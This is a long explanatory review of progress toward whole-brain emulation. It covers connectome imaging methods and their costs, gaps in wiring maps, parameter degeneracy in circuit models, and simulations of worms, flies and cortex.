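Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that a light microscope can show details that would otherwise be too small to see. Researchers infuse the tissue with a polymer that swells in water and pulls everything apart evenly, up to twenty times in each direction. Zanichelli and colleagues report an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres across the image, which is enough to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex.

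Its main advantage over electron microscopy is that it can show molecules. Coloured labels attach to chosen proteins, and the microscope records where each colour appears. The non-profit research organisation E11 Bio says it can detect more than 20 kinds of label in the same tissue, including ion channels and markers of cell type. But a light microscope shows only what researchers chose to label, whereas an electron microscope shows every stained membrane.

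Labels can also help with tracing. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes E11's system of protein barcodes. E11 uses genetic techniques to make each neuron produce a random combination of 18 marker proteins. Each marker is either present or absent, which gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible barcodes. If two fragments some distance apart have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron, so software can join them without a person following the branch between them.

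Eighteen markers are too few for a large volume. If all the combinations were equally likely, about 37% of the neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex would share a barcode with at least one other neuron there:

1 − e^(−120,000 / 262,144) ≈ 0.37

Each additional marker doubles the number of barcodes. On the same assumption, 33 markers would give a unique barcode to about 99% of the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain, and a human brain would need 43. Software can also use position and shape to tell neurons apart, so fewer markers may be enough. Payne expects the method to reach millions or billions of combinations.

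A more serious limitation of barcodes for copying a person is that neurons have to make the marker proteins while they are alive, so a laboratory would have to modify the cells of a living human brain before preserving it. Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy without barcodes don't require this, but tracing errors then have to be fixed some other way.

X-ray microscopy, a third option, can image much thicker slices and has resolved individual synapses under specialised laboratory conditions, but it is less mature.

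### What a mouse brain would cost

In 2023 Wellcome, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated the money and time needed to map a full mouse connectome. Asimov Press gives the figures as $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for proofreading and up to 17 years in total. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time.

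The fly data provide a rough check on that number. At the male fly's rate per neuron, 70 million mouse neurons would take about 18,000 person-years. At its rate per cubic millimetre, a mouse brain of about 440 cubic millimetres would take 240,000 person-years. Wellcome's estimate lies between the two, which is reasonable because mouse neurons are larger than a fly's and tracing them can go wrong in more places. The imaging estimate is more optimistic, since it requires each microscope to image tissue about 400 times faster than those in the male fly project did.

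Schons, writing for Asimov Press, now thinks researchers could map the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He bases this on expansion microscopy, E11's barcodes and PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google. Payne's roadmap also predicts a hundredfold reduction in cost within five years, and it breaks the costs down by step:

| Step | Electron microscopy, from Wellcome's estimate | With the savings Payne expects |
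|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | $30 million |
| Aligning images and tracing neurons | $800 million | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | close to nothing |
| Total | about $8–22 billion | about $40–110 million |

Most of the difference is the cost of proofreading. If proofreading became free and nothing else changed, the map would still cost $1.1 billion. Reaching $100 million would also require light microscopes to do the imaging for a tenth of the price and tracing software to become 10 to 100 times cheaper to run.

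It also leaves almost no room for human checking. Asimov Press says that PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. If those are hours of human work, the whole mouse brain would take:

4.4 × 10¹¹ ÷ 67,200 ≈ 6.5 million hours

That is about 3,300 person-years, a thirtieth of Wellcome's estimate. At the $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year that Wellcome's figures imply, the work would still cost $230 million to $690 million. Barcodes would have to remove most of the remaining work.

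Another hidden assumption is that the data can be stored affordably. Payne says that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, and proposes compressing the data as they arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues cite methods that shrink such data up to 128-fold, which would cut the cost to around $10 million. But compression could discard a detail that later turns out to matter, when the tissue is gone and can't be imaged again.

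A price well below Wellcome's looks plausible because proofreading has improved quickly. The five-year schedule has much less support. When Payne published it, E11 had demonstrated its method on part of a mouse hippocampus, and the plan required volume to grow roughly tenfold every year. Payne was also describing his own organisation's technology and looking for partners. McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* reports an estimate of another 10 to 15 years for the mouse.

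The projects with funding are still working on parts of the brain. *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), pays a Harvard group to image 10 cubic millimetres, a fiftieth of a mouse brain, and map the hippocampal formation. A parallel NIH grant, which runs until August 2028, supports the Allen Institute in building an imaging pipeline for the whole mouse brain. Other groups have different goals. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Bock will use his new funding for smaller, comparative maps that other biologists request. This may be better for biology, but it means one of the field's most experienced groups is not trying to map a whole mouse brain.

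### Scaling up to a human brain

A human brain has about 1,230 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and, at roughly 1.25 million cubic millimetres, about 2,800 times the volume. Proofreading should depend on both. Imaging depends on volume. Multiplying the mouse estimates gives:

| | Mouse | Human, scaled by neurons | Human, scaled by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading, 2023 methods | 100,000 person-years | 123 million | 280 million |
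| Imaging, 2023 methods | 100 microscope-years | – | 280,000 |
| Total cost, 2023 methods | $8–22 billion | $10–27 trillion | $22–62 trillion |
| Total cost, newer claim | $100 million | $120 billion | $280 billion |

With 2023 methods, a human connectome would cost a substantial part of the world's annual output. At the newer price, it would cost about as much as the largest engineering projects governments have paid for. Both estimates assume that cost rises in proportion to brain size, so the true cost could be lower or higher. It could be lower because the equipment and software already exist after the first brain is mapped. Payne thinks later mouse maps might cost as little as $10 million each, which would put a human brain at $12–28 billion. Longer axons in the human brain could raise the cost, since they create more chances for a tracing error in each neuron.

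The image data would be enormous too. With voxels 10 nanometres wide and one byte per voxel, imaging 1.25 million cubic millimetres would produce 1.25 zettabytes (1.25 × 10²¹ bytes). One online edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 to 1.4 zettabytes. Another edition gives twice as much, which would be consistent with two bytes per voxel.

Viren Jain, who works on these maps at Google, said in 2024 that mapping a human brain "might take billions of dollars and hundreds of years" (BetaNews). The arithmetic suggests that it would cost more than billions. In 2026 he and Januszewski still described the human brain as out of reach.

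Only copying a particular person requires a map of the whole brain. Builders of a generic brain could combine complete maps of small samples with statistics about the rest, though the resulting wiring would not match any individual's. For them, the kinds of information missing from a map may matter more than how much of the brain it covers.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome shows how many synapses two neurons share. Modellers often use that number to estimate the strength of the connection, but synapses that look alike can differ in strength. If the estimates are far off, excitation and inhibition fall out of balance and the simulated network goes silent or fires uncontrollably, which its builders would notice at once. Smaller errors are worse when the purpose of copying a brain is to preserve its memories, because they could erase those memories while leaving its general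 abilities intact.

A transmitter's effect depends on the receptors, the molecules that detect it at a synapse. Glutamate usually excites neurons in mammals, but Berg and colleagues describe a glutamate-releasing neuron in the fly as inhibitory. A simulation with the right transmitter but the wrong receptor can therefore turn excitation into inhibition. An electron microscope doesn't show receptors, or the types and positions of ion channels, which affect how readily a neuron fires. A network with the wrong channels might respond normally to weak inputs but fail on strong ones.

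Neuromodulators often spread through the tissue instead of acting at a single synapse, so there is no physical connection to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of such signals. A simulation that left out neuromodulators might behave well in one state, such as quiet wakefulness, but be unable to shift its attention or respond to reward, which would impair its learning.

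Neurons also communicate through electrical synapses, pores that let current pass directly from one cell to the next. The 2020 fly map includes only chemical synapses. A simulation built from such a map would lack some pathways, and groups of neurons that should fire together might fire out of sync. Its builders could easily blame the chemical synapses for the errors and spend years adjusting the wrong parameters.

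Glia clear away used transmitter and control the chemical surroundings of neurons. An electron microscope shows their shape but not what they do over time. Leaving them out probably makes little difference to a simulation of a few seconds. Over hours, small errors in these functions could build up until the network stops working.

A connectome is a snapshot, and its most important omission is the rules of plasticity, by which synapses change. Researchers have mapped worms at five stages of development, which shows how wiring differs with age but not what caused each change. This omission would matter most for a generic brain, which has to learn all its skills. There are some signs that maps can help uncover these rules. Januszewski and Jain describe a study of the elephantnose fish that combined a map of part of the hindbrain with other data to explain one form of learning. However, that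 was a specialised circuit with a known function, and most of the cortex has nothing comparable.

Expansion microscopy could fill some of these gaps, especially in data on receptors, channels and transmitters. It cannot measure processes that happen only in living tissue, such as the release of a neuromodulator or changes in a synapse during learning. The worm shows that the gaps matter, because its wiring has been known since 1986, yet nobody has managed to emulate its brain activity. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT quoted by the McGovern Institute, concludes that wiring alone is not enough. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

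### Data as the limit on fidelity

Zanichelli and colleagues call current models across the field "severely data-constrained". They say very few datasets contain both the activity and the wiring of the same individual. Those that do often lack the molecular labels a modeller would need. Google and its partners have released a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring from one larval zebrafish.

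Better microscopes will not remove the limit on recording neural activity in larger brains. Machines can take years to image preserved tissue, but researchers have to record activity while the animal is alive, through tissue that scatters light and tolerates few electrodes. Mapping a mouse brain is mostly a matter of money and engineering, but it may be physically impossible to record all its neurons at once, and researchers have reached only about 1% of them.

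The 2025 report proposes a way round this. Researchers would measure everything in worms, flies and zebrafish, learn how structure predicts function, and apply the relationship to mammals. Wellcome similarly recommends supplementing the full map with many small samples of mouse brain that have recorded activity or molecular labels. The report's plan depends on the relationship holding across species, and the glutamate example shows how it could fail. Small samples from the mouse itself are a safer basis for a mouse model. Human samples of this kind come only from surgery or after death, so a human model would have to rely more on inference from other animals.

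A group led by Ruohan Zhang at the University of Warwick has developed a way to judge simulations by the data behind them. Their "measurement-defined emulation scale", described in the university's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, relates the fidelity a model can achieve to how fine its measurements are, how much of the brain they cover and whether they can be updated as the brain changes. The Fudan simulation would rank low on this scale despite its size, because its wiring is based on MRI.

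The group had in mind digital twins, which are models that stay linked to a living person. They propose combining electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and MRI of the individual's whole brain. The criteria conflict for a copy made by slicing, because the method with the best resolution destroys the brain, so the copy can't be updated from it later. The scale is also less useful for a generic brain. It describes how closely a model can match an individual, but nobody knows how close a match general intelligence requires.

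## Setting what was not measured, and the test on worms and flies

A connectome leaves out many of the numbers that a simulation's equations need. Even a point neuron needs a strength for each input, as well as a threshold and a time constant. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron also needs the density of each kind of ion channel in its membrane. Nobody has measured these values for more than a small share of the neurons in any brain. Modellers therefore borrow them from similar cells, fit them to recordings, or train the model until it can perform a task.

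### Borrowing, fitting and training

Borrowing usually means measuring a few cells of one type and giving their average to the rest. Philip Shiu and colleagues simplified this further in a 2024 model of the whole fruit fly brain, in which every neuron has the same values. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, give its equations:

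τₘ · dv/dt = g − v

τ_g · dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage above rest and g is its input, which fades with time. The time constants are τₘ = 20 ms and τ_g = 5 ms. A spike arrives after a delay of 1.8 ms and adds 0.275 millivolts to g for every synapse the two neurons share, or subtracts it if the sender is inhibitory. When v reaches 7 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets and stays silent for 2.2 ms. With these values, a spike at one synapse can raise a resting neuron's voltage by at most:

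0.275 × (5/20)^(20/15) ≈ 0.043 millivolts

About 160 synapses must therefore deliver a spike at the same moment to make the neuron fire. If some real neurons have half that threshold, 80 would be enough, but the connectome doesn't show which ones do.

To fit a model, researchers run it, compare its activity with recordings, adjust the parameters and run it again. Adjusting thousands of parameters by trial and error would take far too long, so they write the simulation in a way that lets a computer calculate how a slight change in each parameter would affect the mismatch with the recordings. The program then changes every parameter slightly to reduce the mismatch. This is gradient descent, the method that trains ordinary artificial neural networks. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) used it to fit a model of about 67,000 neurons in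 mouse visual cortex. Training took about 6.5 hours on one graphics processor.

If a circuit's job is known, researchers can train the model to do that job instead of fitting it to recordings, and hope that its parameters end up close to the biological ones. *Jaxley*, a paper on a simulator of the same name, describes a network with 64 multi-compartment neurons in its middle layer that was trained to classify handwritten digits. Gradient descent set its 55,000 channel conductances and 51,000 synaptic weights. The method can therefore handle about 100,000 parameters at this level of detail, but the training did not require the values to resemble those of a real cell. A human brain also has about two billion times as many synapses as this network.

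### Many settings, one behaviour

Parameter degeneracy means that many different parameter settings can produce the same observed activity. The standard demonstration comes from a small circuit that drives rhythmic movements of a lobster's stomach. Its neurons fire in bursts, one type after another, in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced the circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. They used five versions of two of the neurons and six of the other, and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from nothing up to a level that almost completely controls the receiving cell. Then they simulated every combination:

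5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits

About 20% of the circuits (4,047,375) produced bursts in the right order. The researchers compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the gaps between bursts. They found that 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, fell within the lobsters' normal range on all 15. These circuits included every combination of the neuron versions, and six of the seven synapses covered their full range of strengths.

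A stricter match did not narrow the parameters much. Prinz and colleagues picked a slow, a medium and a fast rhythm and kept only the circuits that came within 10% of one of them on every feature. Between 207 and 633 circuits remained for each rhythm, and most synapses still varied over the whole range. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) reports much the same for another set of models of this circuit. Their rhythms were alike, but seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

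For the builder of a generic brain, this is partly good news, because there is no single correct setting to find. But the share of working settings probably falls quickly as a network grows. If a larger network contained ten such circuits and each had to be right independently, random choices would succeed with a probability of:

0.022¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁷

Independence is a crude assumption, but the estimate shows why researchers can search the parameters of three neurons exhaustively but need gradient descent for thousands. Animals seem to solve this problem by regulation. Prinz and colleagues suggest that living circuits adjust their channels and synapses towards a target activity, so that a change in one parameter offsets a change in another. A simulation could include such regulation if biologists knew its rules.

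Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether real circuits vary as much as the models do, and whether a database of simulations can settle the matter. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) later studied the question experimentally, and the title of their paper, *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, indicates that interactions between circuits and synapses compensate for differences in neurons' excitability. The dispute matters more to biologists than to people building simulations, because even if every lobster had identical parameters, a recording of the rhythm would not reveal which of the 452,516 settings they shared.

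### Right activity, wrong reasons

Two animals can produce the same neural response with different underlying values, so a model built from their averages can be wrong even if every measurement was correct. Suppose, as a simplification, that a neuron's response equals the strength of its input multiplied by its excitability, and that the response is 12 in both animals. Animal A has an input strength of 2 and an excitability of 6, while animal B has an input strength of 6 and an excitability of 2. A modeller who averages the two animals gets 4 × 4 = 16, a response that neither animal has.

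Now suppose a neuromodulator raises excitability by 1. Animal A's response rises to 2 × 7 = 14, and animal B's to 6 × 3 = 18. A model of A with B's values would have matched the original recording perfectly, but it would now be wrong by 4.

Larger models can go wrong in ways that their output doesn't reveal. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation in Heterogeneous Dentate* (2025) describes 47 working models, with widely different synaptic weights, of a circuit in the hippocampus that makes similar inputs easier to tell apart. In one model, an entire class of neurons, the mossy cells, never fired, yet the network's output and performance were much like those of other models.

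Builders would discover such an error when the network's state changed, for example from waking to sleep. Learning also changes the network's state, because it alters the synapses they fitted. A simulation might therefore pass every test when it is finished, then gradually start to produce meaningless activity during training. Its builders would have to work out whether the fault lay in the learning rule or in a parameter they had set years earlier.

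One way to reduce the risk is to fit many models instead of one. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2026) does this for single neurons. It produces a population of models that match the same spikes, even though their channel densities often differ several-fold. If all the models make the same prediction about a new condition, the degeneracy doesn't affect that prediction. Any disagreement between them shows researchers what to measure next.

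Another way is to test models on disturbed circuits. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares models with and without some biological constraints, such as spikes and separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Some of the constraints improved predictions of what happens when researchers switch neurons on or off with light, both in simulated data and in mice. In related work, Ito and colleagues trained their cortex model only on brief responses to moving stripes, and it also reproduced responses to new contrasts and natural scenes. This is encouraging, although predicting responses to new images is an easier test than predicting activity in a new brain state.

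Errors in some parameters also matter more than errors in others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) finds, in a version of the lobster model, that errors in synaptic conductances disrupt the rhythm less than errors in ion channel conductances. If that holds more widely, it is a problem for connectome-based models, because connectomes show synapses but not ion channels.

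### The worm

*C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, which ought to make it the easiest animal to simulate, but its nervous system is unusual. Most of its neurons seem to signal with smooth changes in voltage instead of spikes, and it relies heavily on chemical signals that travel outside synapses. Its genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes them.

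OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, aims to simulate a whole worm, from ion channels to behaviour. Electrical recordings exist for only a few of the worm's channel types, so the team takes the missing values from related channels in other species. The simulated neurons drive a simulated body that can crawl. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals went only from the neurons to the body as of 2025, so the simulated worm could not respond to anything it touched or smelled. The model had not reproduced learning or navigation by smell or temperature.

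BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds the missing feedback. Its 136 multi-compartment neurons, with 14 types of ion channel, control a body with 96 muscles in a simulated fluid. The team checked the models of five neurons against electrical recordings and derived parameters for the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. The team then tuned the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The simulated worm moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag.

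To measure the match, the team compared how strongly the activity of pairs of neurons rose and fell together in the model and in the worm. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. This test is weaker than it looks, because the team had tuned the synapses to reproduce this kind of activity. The team also did not strictly require each synapse to have the effect that its transmitter implies, so some connections may be excitatory in the model but inhibitory in the worm.

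Removing the synapses, the electrical connections or the neurons' branches disrupted the activity and impaired forward movement, so the behaviour depends on the network's structure. But the model includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, covers only one behaviour and does not learn.

The best evidence on how well wiring predicts activity is Randi and colleagues' 2023 atlas of signal propagation. They activated neurons in the worm's head with light while imaging the rest, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the signals often took different routes from those the wiring predicts, because some travelled outside synapses. Many of the fast effects depended on the vesicles in which neurons store neuropeptides.

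This is a problem for fitting as well as for borrowing. Suppose a peptide carries a signal between two neurons and the model has only synapses. Fitting will strengthen some chain of synapses between them to make up for the missing peptide. The model will match the recordings only until the amount of peptide changes. More recordings of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

Some researchers leave out the wiring. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms to predict the next moment from the previous ones. Predictions held up for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each, and sometimes 30. Each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. On that trend, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The networks had no senses and produced no behaviour, so even a perfect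 network would only have forecast neural activity.

Zanichelli and colleagues cite findings that up to 40 or 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Although such worms behave normally, a network built by averaging data from many of them might not.

Haspel and colleagues proposed a more direct approach in 2023, which is to stimulate the worm's neurons systematically, record the effects and work out what each neuron does with its inputs. This would take thousands of hours of experiments, a small effort compared with mapping a mouse brain. If a well-funded attempt failed, that would be much stronger evidence against brain simulation than the present lack of a worm emulation, because earlier projects never had the necessary data. Success would still leave some doubt about mammals, because their neurons, unlike most of the worm's, communicate mainly with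 spikes.

### The fly brain without a body

The fly brain has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, yet simple models of it have done better than models of the worm. Shiu and colleagues fixed the parameters of their model in advance and took its connections from the map of the female brain. They used the model to predict which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

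These tests were easy for the model because it has no background activity, so a neuron fires only if its inputs make it fire. In the standard test, about 20 sugar-sensing neurons fire at 150 spikes a second. Wang and colleagues report that only about 0.3% of the network's neurons, roughly 400, respond. The model therefore provides good evidence about short paths from the senses to the muscles, but very little about the rest of the brain. It provides none about learning, because its synapses are fixed.

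Wang and colleagues moved this model onto Loihi 2, an experimental Intel chip whose many small cores hold their own memory and exchange spikes. The whole network fitted on 12 chips. Simulating one second of the sugar test took 54 milliseconds, compared with 4.4 seconds in Brian 2, an ordinary simulation program. With coarser time steps it took 12 milliseconds, about 350 times faster than Brian 2. The advantage shrank to about threefold when every neuron fired 40 times a second.

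The researchers fit the connections into the chips' small memories by letting inputs with the same strength share one memory entry. The neuron with the most inputs receives connections from 10,356 others but needed at most 165 entries. Like the stored seeds in the LineShine simulation, shared entries work only for synapses that never change. The researchers checked the chips against Brian 2, not against living flies, so their result is only about speed.

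In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the fly's motion-detecting circuits using wiring from a connectome. They then used deep learning to find neuron and synapse properties that let the network detect motion. Although they never fitted the model to neural recordings, its neurons responded much like those in a real fly. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* (2026), this approach made accurate predictions across dozens of experimental conditions.

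This is some of the best evidence that wiring and a task together can determine much of what a wiring map omits. Lappalainen and colleagues found the method more likely to succeed when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in real brains. A plausible reason is that fewer connections leave fewer ways to do the task.

The method also needs a task that researchers can define and that the circuit performs. Motion detection meets both conditions, but nobody can define the task of a patch of human frontal cortex this way. The trained model covers one function of one sensory system, and that function doesn't require forming new memories.

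Researchers have sometimes predicted what neurons do without a simulation. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, describe how researchers predicted from wiring alone that a group of neurons called Dm3 helps the fly see shapes, and later recordings confirmed it.

### A simulated fly in a simulated body

Adding a simulated body makes the test harder and the result easier to misread. Most controllers for simulated flies are either written by hand or trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful movements. One controller trained this way uses the brain's connectome as its architecture. A video of a simulated fly walking can't show how much of the walking comes from the wiring and how much from the programmer or the training.

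Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, tried to separate these by fitting nothing in their main tests. They used a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses, and gave every neuron the values from Shiu's model. They first tested the network without a body, on 15 pathways whose role in behaviour biologists already knew, and wrote down the criteria for success in advance. They also ran each test on a shuffled network, in which every neuron kept the number and signs of its connections but had different partners. A pathway passed only if it met its criterion with the real wiring and stopped working in the shuffled one.

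Seven of the 15 passed. Sugar-sensing neurons, for example, activated a motor neuron that extends the mouthparts, and bitter taste suppressed the response. In general, a pathway could drive its target if it supplied at least 2% of the target's input synapses.

Some of the failures had clear causes. A neuron called the giant fibre triggers the fly's escape jump, but makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the motor neuron for the jump. In a living fly, electrical synapses carry much of this signal, and the model did not include them. The motor neuron responded once Minnick and colleagues manually added a connection equivalent to at least 104 synapses on each side.

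Other results depended on how active the network was, even with the same wiring. Two neurons called DNa02, one on each side, steer a walking fly. In the silent network, each increased the activity of the legs on its own side. When the researchers gave every neuron random input at 2 spikes a second, DNa02 reduced that activity instead, as it seems to do in the animal, though the effect narrowly missed the threshold set in advance. The same background input made the sugar response too weak to pass.

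The team then connected the network to a simulated body. Odours and approaching objects set the firing of sensory neurons, and the firing of motor neurons controlled the legs. Twenty simulated flies explored nine arenas with 32 odour sources hidden behind walls. The mushroom body in the table is the part of a fly's brain that learns about smells.

| Controller | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
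| Shuffled wiring | 18% |
| Measured wiring, mushroom body disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| Leg commands replayed without the senses | 2% |

The gap between 95% and 18% is hard to explain unless the measured wiring contributes to the behaviour. But the researchers supplied part of the behaviour. Their rules turn motor activity into ready-made forward steps, so the neurons do not have to coordinate six legs, and a command to walk backwards would still move the fly forwards. The steering rule also uses the mushroom body's output directly, so disabling the mushroom body was likely to spoil the steering, whatever its role in a real fly.

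Activity inside the network was also unrealistic. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main neurons. In the model it activated 68%, and two unrelated odours activated almost the same cells. Once started, this activity continued without an odour. The simulated flies that found 95% of the sources apparently had this odour code, so they behaved correctly despite incorrect activity in the network.

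The main cause was a group of excitatory neurons in the fly's first smell centre. Reducing the effect of one class of their synapses to 15% of its original value brought the share of active Kenyon cells down to a median of 6.8%. Minnick and colleagues knew what to correct because other laboratories had measured this activity in living flies. Nobody has such a measurement for most circuits in a human brain.

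Software had also predicted the wrong transmitter for a large neuron that normally inhibits the Kenyon cells, so the neuron excited them in the model. Silencing the labelled member of the pair reduced the activity only from 68% to 61%, so fixing the most obvious error would not have fixed the circuit.

To test learning, the researchers added a rule by which dopamine weakens the mushroom body's output synapses, as it does in flies. After training, the simulated fly turned away from an odour it had approached before. But in the uncorrected network, training on one odour weakened the response to a second odour by about as much. After the correction, the response to an odour that activated none of the same receptor types weakened only 13 to 28% as much as the response to the trained odour.

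This shows that a connectome model can learn something specific, but the model needed a well-understood circuit, a known plasticity rule and a correction based on recordings. General intelligence would require learning across most of the brain, where researchers often lack all three.

### How many neurons to record

Recordings can remove much of the degeneracy, and having a connectome means fewer recordings are needed. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studied this with pairs of simulated networks. A "teacher" network stood in for the brain, and a "student" had the same wiring but did not start with the properties of the teacher's neurons. The researchers fitted the student to the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then tested its predictions for the others.

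Recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the activity of the others well above chance, but the predictions failed without the wiring. The number required depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns that make up the activity. If the activity of a thousand neurons always rises and falls together, they add only one dimension, and recording a few shows what all of them are doing. The theory also indicates which neurons are most worth recording.

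This matters for large brains, where recording everything may be physically impossible. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates that neural activity has about 30 dimensions in the worm and hundreds in zebrafish, and extrapolates to between 10,000 and a million in the mouse. Calcium imaging can already record about a million mouse neurons, which might be enough if the theory applied directly to living brains. The recordings would still be slow, and they come almost entirely from the cortex.

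The theory may not apply so directly. Dimensionality depends on what an animal is doing, and a mouse with its head clamped in front of a screen probably shows only part of its range. An estimate from such sessions will be too low for an animal that explores, sleeps and learns. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also gave the student a correct wiring diagram and the same kind of neurons as the teacher. A real connectome has missing connections and wrong signs, and real brains use signals missing from the student's equations.

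Results from the worm suggest that these differences matter. Atanas and colleagues have recorded about 150 neurons at a time in some 60 freely moving worms, five times the estimated dimensionality. If the number of recordings were the only obstacle, fitting the worm's wiring to such data should already have produced a good model of its head. The more likely obstacles are slow imaging and chemical signals that no model includes, and recording more neurons in the same way would remove neither. Stimulating neurons one by one, as Randi and colleagues did, is more promising because it can detect influences between neurons that don't pass through synapses.

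The theory offers little practical help yet for the human brain. Researchers can record single neurons in people only in clinical settings and in very small areas. Even the lower mouse estimate, 10,000 neurons, is more than electrodes can record at once in any animal. Anyone simulating a human brain would have to take most of the parameters from other species or from training on tasks. The fly's visual system is the best evidence that training can work, but the simulated fly's odour code shows how wrong the result can be when it hasn't been checked against a living brain.

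## Getting a simulated brain to learn

A simulation can run with realistic parameters and still be unable to perform any task. To learn, it needs senses, a body or a substitute for one, plasticity rules, a suitable starting state and years of experience. Researchers have trained detailed networks on narrow tasks, but nearly always with gradient descent rather than the way the brain learns.

### What a running simulation still needs

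Builders have to turn images, sounds and touch into spikes in the right neurons, and turn the spikes of other neurons into movement. Scrambled input can make a good network seem unable to learn, and a powerful decoder on the output side can make a poor network seem capable. Chen, Scherr and Maass (2022), in *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*, measured the decoder's effect in a model of a patch of mouse visual cortex. Before they trained any of the model's synapses, a trained decoder that read every neuron solved five visual tasks with 87% average accuracy. When small groups of neurons inside the network had to signal the answers themselves, accuracy was close to chance, which averaged 42% across the tasks.

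Besides moving, a body signals through hunger, pain and hormones that some outcomes are better than others, and dopamine carries part of this information to the synapses. Without such signals, a simulated brain might still learn regularities in what it sees and hears, but nothing would steer its actions. The simulated world also has to be rich enough for learning to be useful, and it has to run at the same speed as the simulated brain.

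Plasticity is probably the hardest part. The dopamine rule in the fly's mushroom body, for example, weakens a synapse only if the sending neuron is active when the dopamine arrives. In its simplest form it is:

Δw = −η · x · D

Here Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, η sets the speed of learning, x is the activity of the sending neuron and D is the amount of dopamine. Everything the rule needs is present at the synapse. Gradient descent uses a different rule:

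Δw = −η · ∂L/∂w

L is the network's error on a task, and ∂L/∂w is how much that error would change if the strength of one synapse, w, changed slightly. A computer can calculate this for millions of synapses by working backwards through the simulation, but nobody has shown how a synapse in a living brain could obtain this value. Chen and colleagues used gradient descent because biologists don't have enough data on the cortex's plasticity to model it.

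A wrong plasticity rule can fail quickly or slowly. If activity strengthens synapses and stronger synapses make neurons more active, the network soon fires constantly unless another process restrains it. In a slower failure, each new skill overwrites an earlier one. Builders would miss this slower failure in a test that lasted a few seconds or covered a single task.

The starting state matters because two networks with the same statistics can have completely different abilities. Chen and colleagues attribute their untrained network's poor performance to synaptic strengths set from measured averages and spreads, whereas plasticity in a living brain adjusts each synapse individually. Similarly, *Jaxley* reports that training its digit-reading network left the range of synaptic strengths and channel densities roughly unchanged, but resetting some groups of parameters to their initial values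 reduced accuracy, sometimes to chance. A simulation built only from averages therefore has to learn everything else.

Genes and activity before birth give a newborn's brain reflexes and a rough layout, so its wiring isn't random. The brain then keeps adding and removing synapses for years. A simulation with fixed wiring would lack this development, so it would probably learn slowly and level off early, much like a model with too little detail in its neurons.

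Experience also spans far more time than any training run has simulated so far. A year is about 32 million seconds, while the neuron models in *Jaxley* can match recordings up to one second long, and the paper describes training over longer periods as challenging.

### Detailed networks trained on tasks

Spaun, published by Chris Eliasmith and colleagues in 2012, is the best-known early brain model that performed several tasks. It had 2.5 million point neurons, took small images as input and wrote its answers with a simulated arm. Its eight tasks included copying a digit, recalling a list and completing a number pattern. But its builders calculated most of its connection strengths in advance to make each part carry out a chosen function. Spaun is therefore good evidence that spiking neurons can run a designed program, but it provides little evidence about whether a network can learn one from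 experience.

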